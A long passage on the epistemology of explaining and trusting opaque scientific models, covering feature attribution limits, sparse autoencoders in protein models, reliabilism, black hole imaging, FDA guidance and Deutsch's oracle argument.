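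Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to models with many inputs, under two assumptions. The input must be able to vary continuously around the case in question, with some baseline cases outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near that case with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can. Now take any two behaviours, such as rising and falling, and any rule for choosing between them from the attribution. Let specificity be the rule's chance of being right for the worst-case model with the first behaviour, and sensitivity its chance for the worst-case model with the second. Then

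$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin already achieves 1.

Because the theorem concerns worst cases, attributions might still work on the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to small changes in the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods based on the model's behaviour near the case being explained sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did clearly better than guessing on images.

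They recommend changing the input and running the model again. They calculate that for ten inputs, such as the pixels of a watermark, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms. The calculation assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change. Entering a pneumonia patient into a model with and without asthma is the same kind of check. It answers a narrower question than an attribution seems to answer.

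### Features inside a protein model

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to describe the values inside protein language models such as ESM-2, which learns by predicting hidden amino acids, about 15% of each sequence at a time. The smallest version of ESM-2 represents each amino acid as a list of 320 numbers. A single number often responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that the network stores each concept as a direction in the 320-dimensional space, and that it can store far more than 320 concepts this way because only a few apply at once.

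*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) describes an autoencoder that turns the 320 numbers into 10,240 features and then reconstructs the original numbers from them. With $x$ as the list of numbers and $h$ as the features, the standard form, as set out in *PairSAE* (2026), is

$$h = \sigma(Ex + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = Dh + b_{\text{dec}}$$

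The function $\sigma$ leaves most features at zero. Training adjusts the matrices $E$ and $D$ and the offsets $b$ so that $\hat x$ comes close to $x$ with few features active. Each column of $D$ is one direction, and a researcher can look at the proteins that activate it most and try to name what they share.

One test of faithfulness is to replace the network's original numbers with the reconstructed ones. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did this with a much larger version of ESM-2. The network became much worse at predicting hidden amino acids when fewer than ten features were active, but the better autoencoders caused almost no loss with more than 100. The features together therefore preserve most of the information the network uses, but any one of them could still be mislabelled.

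Researchers check the names given to features by comparing the features with what biologists already know. *RumiFold* (2026), which trains a language model to fold proteins and answer questions about them, compared the model's features with database annotations on 100,000 proteins. Of the active features, 13.7% matched an annotation closely enough to receive a label, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary of features. Most of the labelled features detect a family of related proteins or a standard building block. Some detect active sites, where a protein carries out its chemistry. Of the 69 kinds of active site in the database, 19 had a feature of their own.

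In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) distinguish verifying a concept that researchers already have in mind from discovering a new one. Database labels are useful only for verifying. Most features have no label, and these could include unknown biology, quirks of the network or artefacts of the autoencoder. Researchers can't use the database to tell which is which.

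A label that fits a feature in some cases may not fit it in others. Evo 2, a language model for DNA, has a feature that its developers linked to prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested this feature on other genomes. In some, it was active only where there was a prophage, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. It scored 0.636 as a prophage detector, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while a classifier built on Evo 2 scored 0.680. The feature did respectably given that nobody trained it to find prophages, but "prophage" describes it only approximately.

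### Readable features in random networks

If a method finds meaningful features in a trained network, it should find far fewer in a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They had another language model describe each feature, then measured how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

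However, features of random networks tended to respond to one word or a few at every depth, while features in the later layers of trained networks were less tied to particular words. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which even a random network may largely preserve. Protein sequences also have recurring patterns, so finding a feature that detects a common one doesn't prove that the network learned any biology. The result may not carry over fully, though, because trained and random networks were easier to tell apart in the smallest language models, and earlier work on chess had found much better features in trained networks.

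In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. They fixed its directions at or near random values, or used random rules for when a feature is active. These autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on the usual tests. The best scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fit the features, compared with 0.90 after full training. On a test of editing the network's behaviour through its features, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

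In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known directions to count how many an autoencoder recovered. When some directions were much more common than others, as is realistic, three of the four designs found only 7–9% of the directions, although they reconstructed 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. *RumiFold* used TopK autoencoders, which is somewhat reassuring, but TopK still missed more than half of the directions in this experiment.

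The Rashomon effect applies to autoencoders too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In one test on a language model, autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of their features. TopK autoencoders were among the less consistent types. A biologist who builds a hypothesis on one feature should therefore check that it reappears when she retrains the autoencoder from different starting values.

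She should also check that the network uses the feature. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of models for genetic variants, reports that in some parts of protein language models, up to 63% of the strongest links connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance. It cautions that this correlation doesn't prove the model relies on structure. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends changing the feature and seeing whether the output changes as predicted.

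Even removing part of a network to see how its output changes can mislead. Hu and colleagues point to experiments on zebra finches, in which temporarily silencing one brain region immediately stopped the birds from singing, but permanently destroying it caused only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions that the song depended on. Networks can likewise compensate for a missing part, so a change in output shows that the part matters in some way but not what it does.

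### Searching for a formula

In a common version of symbolic regression, a program generates random formulas from the inputs, constants and operations such as addition and square roots. It scores each formula by its error plus a penalty for length, then alters and recombines the best ones to make the next generation. A formula fitted to measurements is a model that is interpretable by design, while one fitted to a network's outputs, as in the test of the orbit transformer, is a post-hoc explanation. The explanation's faithfulness is easy to test by comparing the formula's outputs with the network's on new inputs.

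Suppose the data are the lengths and periods of pendulums. On Earth, pendulums 0.25, 1 and 4 metres long take about 1, 2 and 4 seconds to swing back and forth. The formula $T = L$ is short but fits badly. The formula $T = 2\sqrt{L}$ fits to within 1%. A longer formula might fit the measurement noise slightly better but would be penalised for its length, so the search should return $T = 2\sqrt{L}$.

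Physics gives the period of a small swing as $T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$, where $g$ is the strength of gravity. The fitted formula is accurate and completely readable, but it leaves out gravity, the force that makes a pendulum swing. Its 2 stands for $2\pi/\sqrt{g}$, which looks like a constant because $g$ was practically the same in all the data. On the Moon, the same pendulums would take about two and a half times as long to swing.

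### From the model to the world

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better models and better explanations cannot by themselves show that a model works the same way as the phenomenon it predicts. Scientists establish a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison uses any information about how the phenomenon produces the outcomes.

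They then consider the extreme case of two models that match the phenomenon on every input. Only one has the same internal structure as the phenomenon, but each comes with an explanation that is perfectly faithful to the model. A scientist who has the first model and takes its explanation as an account of the world will believe something true, but only by luck, because with the second model she would have had exactly the same evidence and believed something false.

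One reply is to build the right structure into the model, so that a faithful explanation must describe the phenomenon. Oh and Jin accept that this can work, but point out that the modeller has then assumed the structure rather than learned it from the model. The structure is also guaranteed only at the level of detail the modeller specified. Below that level, the network can compute each step in different ways.

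They conclude that a reliable model and a faithful explanation can yield hypotheses about a mechanism but not findings. They add that even a hypothesis worth pursuing needs outside support, because an explanation presents artefacts of the data in the same way as real causes. In the Covid-19 X-ray study, the explanations highlighted both the lungs and the letters that mark left and right on the image. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed that the letters affected the networks' predictions by swapping them between images, but recognising that the letters are irrelevant to the disease requires knowledge of radiology.

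The argument seems right about observational data, but too strong if the outcomes include experimental results. A model that correctly predicts growth when gene A is silenced, when gene B is silenced and when both are silenced has captured which gene matters, so a faithful explanation of the model would get this right too. Oh and Jin could reply that choosing those experiments took knowledge from outside the model. That is true, but it means the gap depends on which tests scientists have run. Such tests still can't check the steps by which the gene affects growth.

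### Is opacity the obstacle?

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) also attributes the difficulty to "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Her simplest example is a model whose every step can be followed. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling simulated neighbourhoods by placing coins on a checkerboard and moving any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own type. The board ended up segregated, but the model showed only how segregation could arise. Later studies of where people want to live provided some limited evidence that such preferences are a cause of actual segregation.

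Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. The first identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Dermatologists already know much about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so she thinks the network can add to their understanding. The second predicts many diseases from medical records. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because screening is so routine that having had the test reveals little. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. The third infers sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers took its accuracy as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, although many of the cues it uses, such as grooming, are cultural. Sullivan concludes that opacity can't explain why we can learn more from some of these networks than from others.

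The comparison shows that opacity is only part of the problem, but it doesn't remove the need to explain the model. Evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer supports the first network only if the network relies on the mole and not, for example, on a ruler that a doctor placed beside it. Sullivan herself uses post-hoc methods to rule out such cases, and accepts that a model would offer little understanding if we knew only its inputs and outputs.

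In *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Oh (2024) answers Rudin's objection that post-hoc explanations are inexact. He argues that readable models are inexact too, since they simplify the world just as a post-hoc explanation simplifies a network. He adds that scientists have always learned from simplified models, provided they knew the limits and tested the results. The comparison is fair, but readable models have one fewer approximation to check. Oh values explanations as sources of hypotheses that experiments must then test, which is compatible with his later paper with Jin.

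His main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognize the disease in images of pancreas tissue. Diabetes research has focused on the beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied more on other hormone-producing cells and on nerve tissue. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the tissue directly and found that the clusters of hormone-producing cells lay closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass.

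### What turns a candidate into a finding

In the diabetes study, the measured association with fat cells no longer depends on the network or on any explanation of it. The proposed mechanism, that chemical signals from the fat cells impair their neighbours, is still a hypothesis. Diabetes might instead cause the changes in the tissue, or something else might cause both. Exposing healthy cell clusters to fat cells would help to decide between these possibilities.

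Intervening on the phenomenon gives the most direct evidence about an explanation, as with silencing one gene and not the other. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a recent study of small antibody fragments called nanobodies, has not yet taken this step. It found some features that match known causes of heat resistance and others that point to amino acids nobody had linked to it. The matches make the method more credible. To establish that the newly identified amino acids also contribute, a laboratory would have to replace them and measure whether the nanobody unfolds at a lower temperature.

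When scientists can't intervene, they can look for cases where the rival explanations predict different results. To find out whether an X-ray network relies on signs of disease or on the patient's position, Oh and Jin suggest looking at a ward that positions every patient the same way. Well-tested theory can also help check an explanation. For pendulums, the law of gravity explains the constant in the formula and predicts its value on the Moon.

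## Is a record of reliability enough for trust?

People rely on many things they can't explain. Most drivers don't know how their brakes work, but they know that brakes nearly always stop a car. According to reliabilism, a view in philosophy, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. If the same holds for predictive models, biologists can be justified in believing AlphaFold's predictions without an explanation of the network or of protein folding.

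### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied reliabilism to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. On this view, a researcher is justified in believing a claim about a simulation's results if the belief comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. A single success does not make a simulation reliable. They illustrate this with an espresso machine, an example from Alvin Goldman, the philosopher whose version of reliabilism they adapt. An unreliable machine can make a good cup by luck, but if a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next one will probably be good too.

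Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. One is verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and comparing its results with measurements. Another is robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result. Ajelli and colleagues, for example, compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that followed individual people and one that followed whole local populations. The other two are the past successes and failures of the methods used, and expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own. A learned model such as GraphCast has no physical equations to verify, so the evidence for its reliability has to come more from validation.

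Goldman's reliabilism does not require anyone to show that a process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek require researchers to give reasons for trusting their checks. Those reasons depend on further methods, and the two philosophers admit they cannot say where the chain ends. In practice it often ends with measurement. CASP's organizers, for example, compare predictions with structures determined by laboratory methods that biologists have tested for decades.

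In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning and argues that accuracy alone does not make a model reliable. His example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to separate convicted or wanted people from others, using about 1,850 identity photographs. It reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so overfitting probably did not explain the original score. Durán replies that a face still cannot justify the belief that someone is a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions. Besides evidence of a model's technical performance, he wants evidence that it fits established scientific knowledge and has survived scrutiny by other researchers.

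Durán's example creates a problem for his own definition, which calls an algorithm reliable if its outputs are true most of the time. If the network could classify new people correctly, it would meet that definition, however poor the science behind it. The better objection is that Wu and Zhang's record was too narrow. A network that is accurate on one collection of photographs may not be accurate on others, as happened with the Covid-19 X-ray networks, and Durán doubts that this one would score as well on a larger and more varied set. Knowledge of crime gives us a strong reason to suspect that the network used a shortcut. Computational reliabilism therefore draws on knowledge of the phenomenon, even though it doesn't require an explanation of the model.

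Durán adds that a model may be reliable in one place but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, had some success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the judgement of local doctors. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), which applies Durán's view, describes reliability as a reason to act on a model's outputs, though new evidence can overturn that reason.

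### The comparison with drug trials

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists learned how it relieves pain, and nobody fully knows why lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. London concludes that doctors should not prefer an explainable model to a more accurate opaque one just because they can explain it.

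Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. In the 1980s they gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but a large randomized trial found that patients who took either of two of the drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo.

In such a trial, chance alone decides who gets the drug, so the groups should not differ systematically in anything else. The difference in deaths then shows what happens when doctors use the drug. A held-out test of a predictive model shows only how often its predictions match outcomes under existing practice. The pneumonia networks did well on such a test, although using their predictions to send asthma patients home could have killed people. To get comparable evidence for a model, researchers would have to compare patients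 whose doctors used it with patients whose doctors did not. Even then, they might miss the harm if the trial included few people with asthma.

Test results for drugs also carry over to new patients better than those for models. An aspirin tablet made tomorrow will be chemically the same as those already tested, and human bodies work in much the same way in different hospitals. A network's inputs can change when a hospital buys a new scanner, and retraining produces a new model that needs new tests.

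Weather models fit London's comparison better than medical models do. A forecast does not change the weather, so comparing forecasts with outcomes measures how reliable they are, and ECMWF can do this every day. AlphaFold's predictions do not change proteins either, but the proteins whose structures laboratories have been able to measure are not a random sample of all proteins. London is right that good evidence of reliability doesn't have to include a mechanism, but the evidence has to come from conditions like those in which people will use the model.

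### Instruments, experts and neural networks

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can be justified in trusting deep learning, but denies that a model's past accuracy is enough to justify that trust. Many networks that fit the same data equally well behave differently in use. In some fields, extreme events are also so varied that no test set covers them all. Duede therefore asks whether scientists could trust a network for the same reasons they trust an instrument or an expert.

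Some instruments depend on a physical process that works the same way every time. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks electrons loose from a gas, and these knock loose more electrons until there is a measurable pulse. Users don't have to understand the process; seventeenth-century astronomers improved their telescopes without an adequate theory of how lenses bend light. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out procedures based on principles that experts can state and defend. Duede argues that a trained network fits neither description, because no physical process connects its output directly to the thing it predicts and nobody can state the principles that its parameters implement.

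Trust in experts depends on reasons that someone can inspect. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because somebody has checked the proof. Even if a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them in this way.

Deep learning networks seem to differ less from instruments than Duede suggests. A mercury thermometer tested only in warm weather would fail at about −39 °C, where mercury freezes, and its past accuracy would not have shown this. But a tester can find most of a thermometer's limits by varying a few conditions. A network with thousands of inputs could fail in many more ways, so its record justifies trusting it only on cases close to those already tested. Duede's argument is therefore strongest against using a network in new conditions, and much weaker against using AlphaFold for ordinary proteins. He concludes that deep learning needs a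 new kind of justification, which experiments on the networks might eventually help to provide.

### Knowing the parts of a climate model

Climate scientists cannot check a projection for 2080 until 2080, and by then the climate may differ from any in the data used to build the model. *Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science* (O'Loughlin, 2026) argues that trust in climate models depends on "component-level understanding", the ability to identify which part of a model makes it work well or badly.

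Researchers have studied how one climate model's treatment of clouds affects the warming it predicts from extra carbon dioxide. In learned models, they have traced unstable behaviour to layers without physical constraints and to unsuitable mathematical representations of the data. Once researchers suspect a component, they can change it and see whether the fault disappears.

This kind of understanding is less than a full explanation of the model. An engineer may know that a certain layer makes forecasts unstable without knowing what the layer's trained parameters represent. Where no record of reliability exists, this understanding still lets scientists ask how the model would behave under other conditions. But it cannot replace the record, because a model whose parts scientists understand may still leave out a process that becomes important in a warmer climate.

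### Imaging black holes

Astronomers also work where they can't check the answer directly. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, examine the Event Horizon Telescope (EHT), a network of radio telescopes around the world that produced the first image of a black hole's shadow. If $I(x,y)$ is the brightness of the sky at each point, each pair of telescopes measures a value of

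$$V(u,v) = \iint I(x,y)\, e^{-2\pi i (ux+vy)}\, dx\, dy$$

where $u$ and $v$ depend on the distance and direction between the two telescopes. With every value of $V$, astronomers could calculate the image exactly. The EHT has too few telescopes to measure most of them, so many very different images fit the data. An imaging algorithm has to choose among these by making assumptions, for instance that brightness is never negative and varies smoothly.

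The EHT team compared several algorithms, each with many settings. For M87\*, the black hole in the galaxy M87, every algorithm produced a ring. The positions of bright spots on the ring varied with the algorithm and settings, so the team did not trust those positions. For Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, the images fell into four groups, three with a ring and one without.

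None of these algorithms was a neural network, but Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers could establish trust in an opaque network in a similar way. The training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and the developers should track any biases they introduce. They should also test the network on objects that astronomers have already studied by other means. If astronomers want to use it beyond those objects, its results should agree with those of independent methods. Doboszewski and Elder see little need to explain the network when these conditions hold.

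They apply the conditions to PRIMO, a machine-learning method that made a sharper image of M87\* from the same 2017 data. PRIMO learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots how an image's coarse and fine features are related, and used these patterns to fill in the missing measurements. The finest details in its image therefore depend on the simulations, and no independent method can yet confirm those details. PRIMO's agreement with the original image is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulations used a black hole mass derived partly from that image. However, PRIMO still produced accurate reconstructions in a test that replaced the simulations with random blobs, though it needed more components.

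PRIMO does not use a neural network, and people can follow its algorithm fairly well. The doubts about the fine detail in its images come from its training data and the lack of an independent check. An opaque network that agreed with several independent methods would deserve more trust than PRIMO. But agreement is good evidence only if the methods are unlikely to make the same mistake, and an error in the EHT's data would affect every method that uses them.

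The simulations of Sagittarius A\* also show a limit of understanding a model component by component. The EHT team compared them with eleven observed properties of the black hole and its surroundings. Six of the more exploratory simulations matched all eleven at first, but each failed at least one after a longer run. Although physicists had chosen the equations themselves, they could not tell whether the mismatch came from the physics, a measurement or the numerical calculation.

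### Outputs that can be checked one by one

Scientists don't have to trust a model if they can check each of its outputs. Finding the two prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply a proposed pair to check it. Duede says that in such cases opacity makes no difference to what scientists should believe. It becomes a problem when they treat an output as a claim about the world that they could justify only by examining how the model produced it. He distinguishes between discovery, in which a model produces an idea, and justification, in which scientists establish that the idea is true.

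Doboszewski and Elder describe a search for asteroids in the Hubble Space Telescope's archive. Volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails in the images, and researchers used these to train a network, which then flagged 2,487 more possible trails. The scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. Nearly a third remained unconfirmed, but this did little harm because people looked at each one. These checks could not reveal trails the network had missed, so anyone estimating the total number of asteroids would still need to know how often it misses one.

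Mathematics offers a more complete check. Some models can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step against the rules of logic. Readers can accept these proofs without trusting the model if they trust the checking program and confirm that the formal statement means what they think it does. If a model writes its proof in ordinary mathematical prose, readers must check the argument themselves or rely on the model's record. Few scientific predictions are as easy to check as a formal proof.

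### Decisions about people

In a 2019 paper, Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions, such as those in medicine and criminal justice. According to Doboszewski and Elder, she thinks readable models can generally be as accurate as opaque ones, although building them takes more work and knowledge of the subject. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model supports her, since it was as accurate as a popular opaque method, but its 46 features had clear medical meanings. Her claim is harder to defend for images or protein sequences, and nobody seems to have built a readable model that matches AlphaFold.

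Some of the reasons for using readable models have little to do with reliability. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, and its maker keeps the details secret. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black people. Rudin objected that ProPublica had built its own model to reproduce the scores, which could not show how COMPAS calculated them. Defendants may have a right to know the reasons for a decision, including whether race played a part, and a good record of predictions would not satisfy that right. This reason for using readable models does not apply when the predictions are about objects such as black holes.

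Humphreys also objected to relying on a record because a method can be right nearly every time and still make rare errors that are too serious to accept. A failure rate of one in a thousand may be fine for a rain forecast but unacceptable for a drug dose. The evidence a user needs therefore depends on how much harm an error would do, and when that harm is very great, an opaque model may need a bound on its errors that nobody can yet provide.

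The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a similar principle for drugs. Its 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, concerns models that companies use to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry*, the FDA would judge a model's credibility for a specific "context of use", based on the risk involved. The company would define the question and the model's role in answering it, assess the risk, plan and carry out tests of the model, document the results and decide whether the model is good enough for that role.

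The risk depends on how much the model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A model that alone decides which participants in a drug trial can go home without monitoring would need much stronger evidence than one whose results are also checked by a laboratory test. Under the draft guidance, the FDA would mainly expect evidence matched to the risk. It would also expect companies to describe how they built and tested a model, but would not generally require them to explain each output. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA does not appear to have issued a final version by October 2026.

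The draft leaves out models used only to discover drugs. A molecule suggested by an opaque model must go through the same trials as any other, so regulators can judge the molecule without having to trust the model.

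## Could a perfect predictor without explanations guide research?

In *The Theory of Everything*, the first chapter of his 1997 book *The Fabric of Reality*, the physicist David Deutsch imagines that an alien scientist gives us an "oracle" that correctly predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but provides no explanations. He argues that we would still need explanatory theories, even for purely practical work.

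### The exploding spaceship

His argument has roughly these steps:

1. The oracle only predicts the outcomes of experiments, so someone must first choose an experiment and describe it.
2. If engineers enter the design of a spaceship and the plan of a test flight, the oracle predicts how the flight will go. It does not produce the design.
3. If the prediction is that the ship will explode on take-off, it does not include a way to prevent the explosion.
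4. To find a remedy, the engineers have to understand how the ship is meant to work, and for that they need an explanation.
5. In the same way, the oracle can predict the result of an experiment that tests a theory, but only after someone has thought of the theory and the test.
6. The oracle would therefore replace experiments, but not theories.

Deutsch adds that we already have one such oracle, the physical world, which we consult by doing experiments. Using the alien oracle would often be cheaper and safer than experimenting, since no test pilot would have to fly the ship. But some experiments would be harder to describe to the oracle than to carry out.

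He allows a partial exception for weather forecasting, where a complete and perfect forecast might satisfy us almost as well as a theory. Real forecasts are incomplete, so he wants to know the reasons for them. If tomorrow's wind comes from a distant hurricane, he should take more precautions than if it comes from a nearby area of high pressure. A forecast that included the probability of dangerous wind at his house would meet much of that need without mentioning a hurricane. The exception probably covers any field where people keep asking the same question and can use the answer directly, as is often the case when predicting a protein's shape from its sequence.

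Deutsch also points out that scientists reject most theories without testing them. Nobody has tested whether eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold, because the theory doesn't explain how the cure would work. Infinitely many theories have the same flaw, so even a very fast oracle could not test them all. In his 2016 paper on experimental tests, Deutsch calls an explanation bad if it seems not to account for what it should explain, if it conflicts with otherwise good explanations, or if it could easily be adapted to account for anything.

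However, researchers can also choose what to test without relying on an explanation. *The Legibility Problem* (Carter, 2026) describes how the diabetes drug metformin came out of herbal medicine, followed by chemical purification, animal studies and clinical trials. Scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Experience with a herb can be a good reason to test it, but nobody has such experience with grass as a cure for colds.

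### The case for instrumentalism

Deutsch argues against instrumentalism, the view that a scientific theory is only a tool for making predictions. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that what matters is predicting the images on astronomers' photographic plates, and that it makes no difference whether we ascribe those images to gravitational fields or to curved space and time. Deutsch (1998), in *A new fabric of reality?*, compares this attitude to that of the Inquisition, which made Galileo declare that his theory only described appearances.

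Instrumentalism is more reasonable than the comparison suggests. Physicists have often predicted phenomena well while being wrong about what underlies them. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin said that the ether, the supposed medium for light, was the only thing in physics certain to exist. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept the equations for light. An instrumentalist can say that only the predictive part of the theory was worth keeping.

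Some philosophers also doubted that understanding was a proper subject for the philosophy of science. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn and colleagues, 2022) recalls that Hempel considered it subjective, a psychological by-product of research. According to *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the philosopher Henk de Regt has since proposed a more practical standard, that a theory is intelligible if scientists can recognize its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. An engineer who understands rockets knows without calculating that a heavier ship needs more thrust. Others can test this skill, and it helps her decide which designs are worth entering into the oracle.

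An instrumentalist could accept all this and still reply to Deutsch that theories are instruments for choosing experiments as well as predicting their results, and that they don't have to be true for either purpose. Engineers can design a working spaceship with Newton's theory of gravity, although general relativity has replaced his account of what gravity is. The oracle argument shows that explanations are useful, but not that they describe reality.

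### Deutsch and the Bayesians

The AI researcher Richard Ngo compares Deutsch's view with a Bayesian one in *Deutsch and Yudkowsky on scientific explanation* (2021). Bayesians treat belief as a matter of probabilities that we should revise as evidence comes in. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defends an idealized version called Solomonoff induction, in which every hypothesis is a computer program that outputs predictions. Programs that contradict the data drop out, and the rest vote on what comes next. For a possible next observation $x$,

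$$P(x \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum covers the programs $p$ that reproduce the data and then output $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of a program in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple programs count most. No real computer could carry out the full calculation.

Ngo rejects several of Deutsch's arguments against such views. Deutsch holds that a good explanation is hard to vary because the explanation needs every part of it. Ngo thinks this is nearly the same as simplicity. "The gods did it" sounds simple, but a version that predicted the data would have to contain the data, which would make it very long. He also defends theories that only predict, because they can lead to better ones. Newton's law of gravity did not explain why gravity weakens with the square of the distance, but it helped scientists develop theories that did.

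But Ngo considers the oracle a strong objection to Solomonoff induction. The most probable program might just simulate our world and be as hard to understand as the world itself. A Bayesian might reply that such a program must contain the true laws of physics somewhere, but finding them there could be as hard as finding them by studying nature.

Solomonoff induction also starts with every possible hypothesis, while scientists have to think of theirs. A contributor to the forum discussion *The worldview of David Deutsch* complains that Bayesians tend to be incurious about where hypotheses come from. A perfect predictor only evaluates proposals, so scientists would still have to come up with them.

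### Search without explanation

A computer program can make the proposals. The crudest method is to try everything. Suppose there are $10^{60}$ candidate molecules for a drug, and the oracle can answer a million queries a second. Checking all of them would take

$$\frac{10^{60}}{10^{6}\ \text{per second}} = 10^{54}\ \text{seconds}$$

The universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old, so this blind search is hopeless. It would succeed only if good candidates were common. Random guessing would find a working molecule in about 17 minutes if one in a billion worked, but it would take about two million times the age of the universe if only one in $10^{30}$ did.

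A program can do far better by using earlier predictions to choose later queries. Take a protein of 100 amino acids that binds weakly to a target. Replacing any one amino acid with any of the 19 alternatives gives 1,900 variants. The program queries the oracle about all of them, keeps the variant that binds best, and repeats, without anyone having to explain why a protein binds. Each round takes about two milliseconds, so a thousand rounds take about two seconds. The search may get stuck at a protein that no single replacement improves, but the program can start again from a different one.

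Engineers could treat the spaceship in the same way. They could ask the oracle what would happen in the same launch if each part were altered in turn, and what a pressure gauge in each fuel line would show. If a stronger seal prevents the explosion, they have a remedy, which then gives them the beginning of an explanation. Deutsch's claim that they would have to understand the ship first is therefore too strong, although they would need to know enough to list its parts and some sensible alterations.

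If the predictor is a neural network $f$, designers can also use gradient ascent:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x f(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current design, the gradient $\nabla_x f$ gives the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Each step changes only the design and keeps the network's parameters fixed. A molecule cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount, so designers would apply the method to a continuous code for molecules. They could also use a generator, a network trained on known examples that produces new ones for the predictor to rank.

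The game-playing program AlphaZero shows how far search can go when prediction is perfect. The rules of chess determine exactly which position follows each move and which positions are wins. According to Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* (2026), AlphaZero started with only these rules and no theory of good chess, played millions of games against itself, and within a day was playing at a superhuman level with highly original moves.

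The rules of chess define the legal moves and what counts as winning, but in research people have to decide what can be varied and what the goal is. A search for a molecule that kills bacteria in a dish might return bleach. The prediction would be correct, but the goal would be wrong, and only someone who knows that the patient must survive would correct it. Deutsch's argument still holds for choosing goals and what to vary, but it is much weaker for the search that follows.

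Deutsch's oracle may provide explanations too. One possible experiment is to have a hundred physicists work on gravity for fifty years and then read their report. A perfect oracle could predict the report's text, including any explanations in it. Deutsch could answer that nobody could describe the physicists precisely enough for this, and that the explanations would still come from the work of theorists, even if the oracle only predicted that work.

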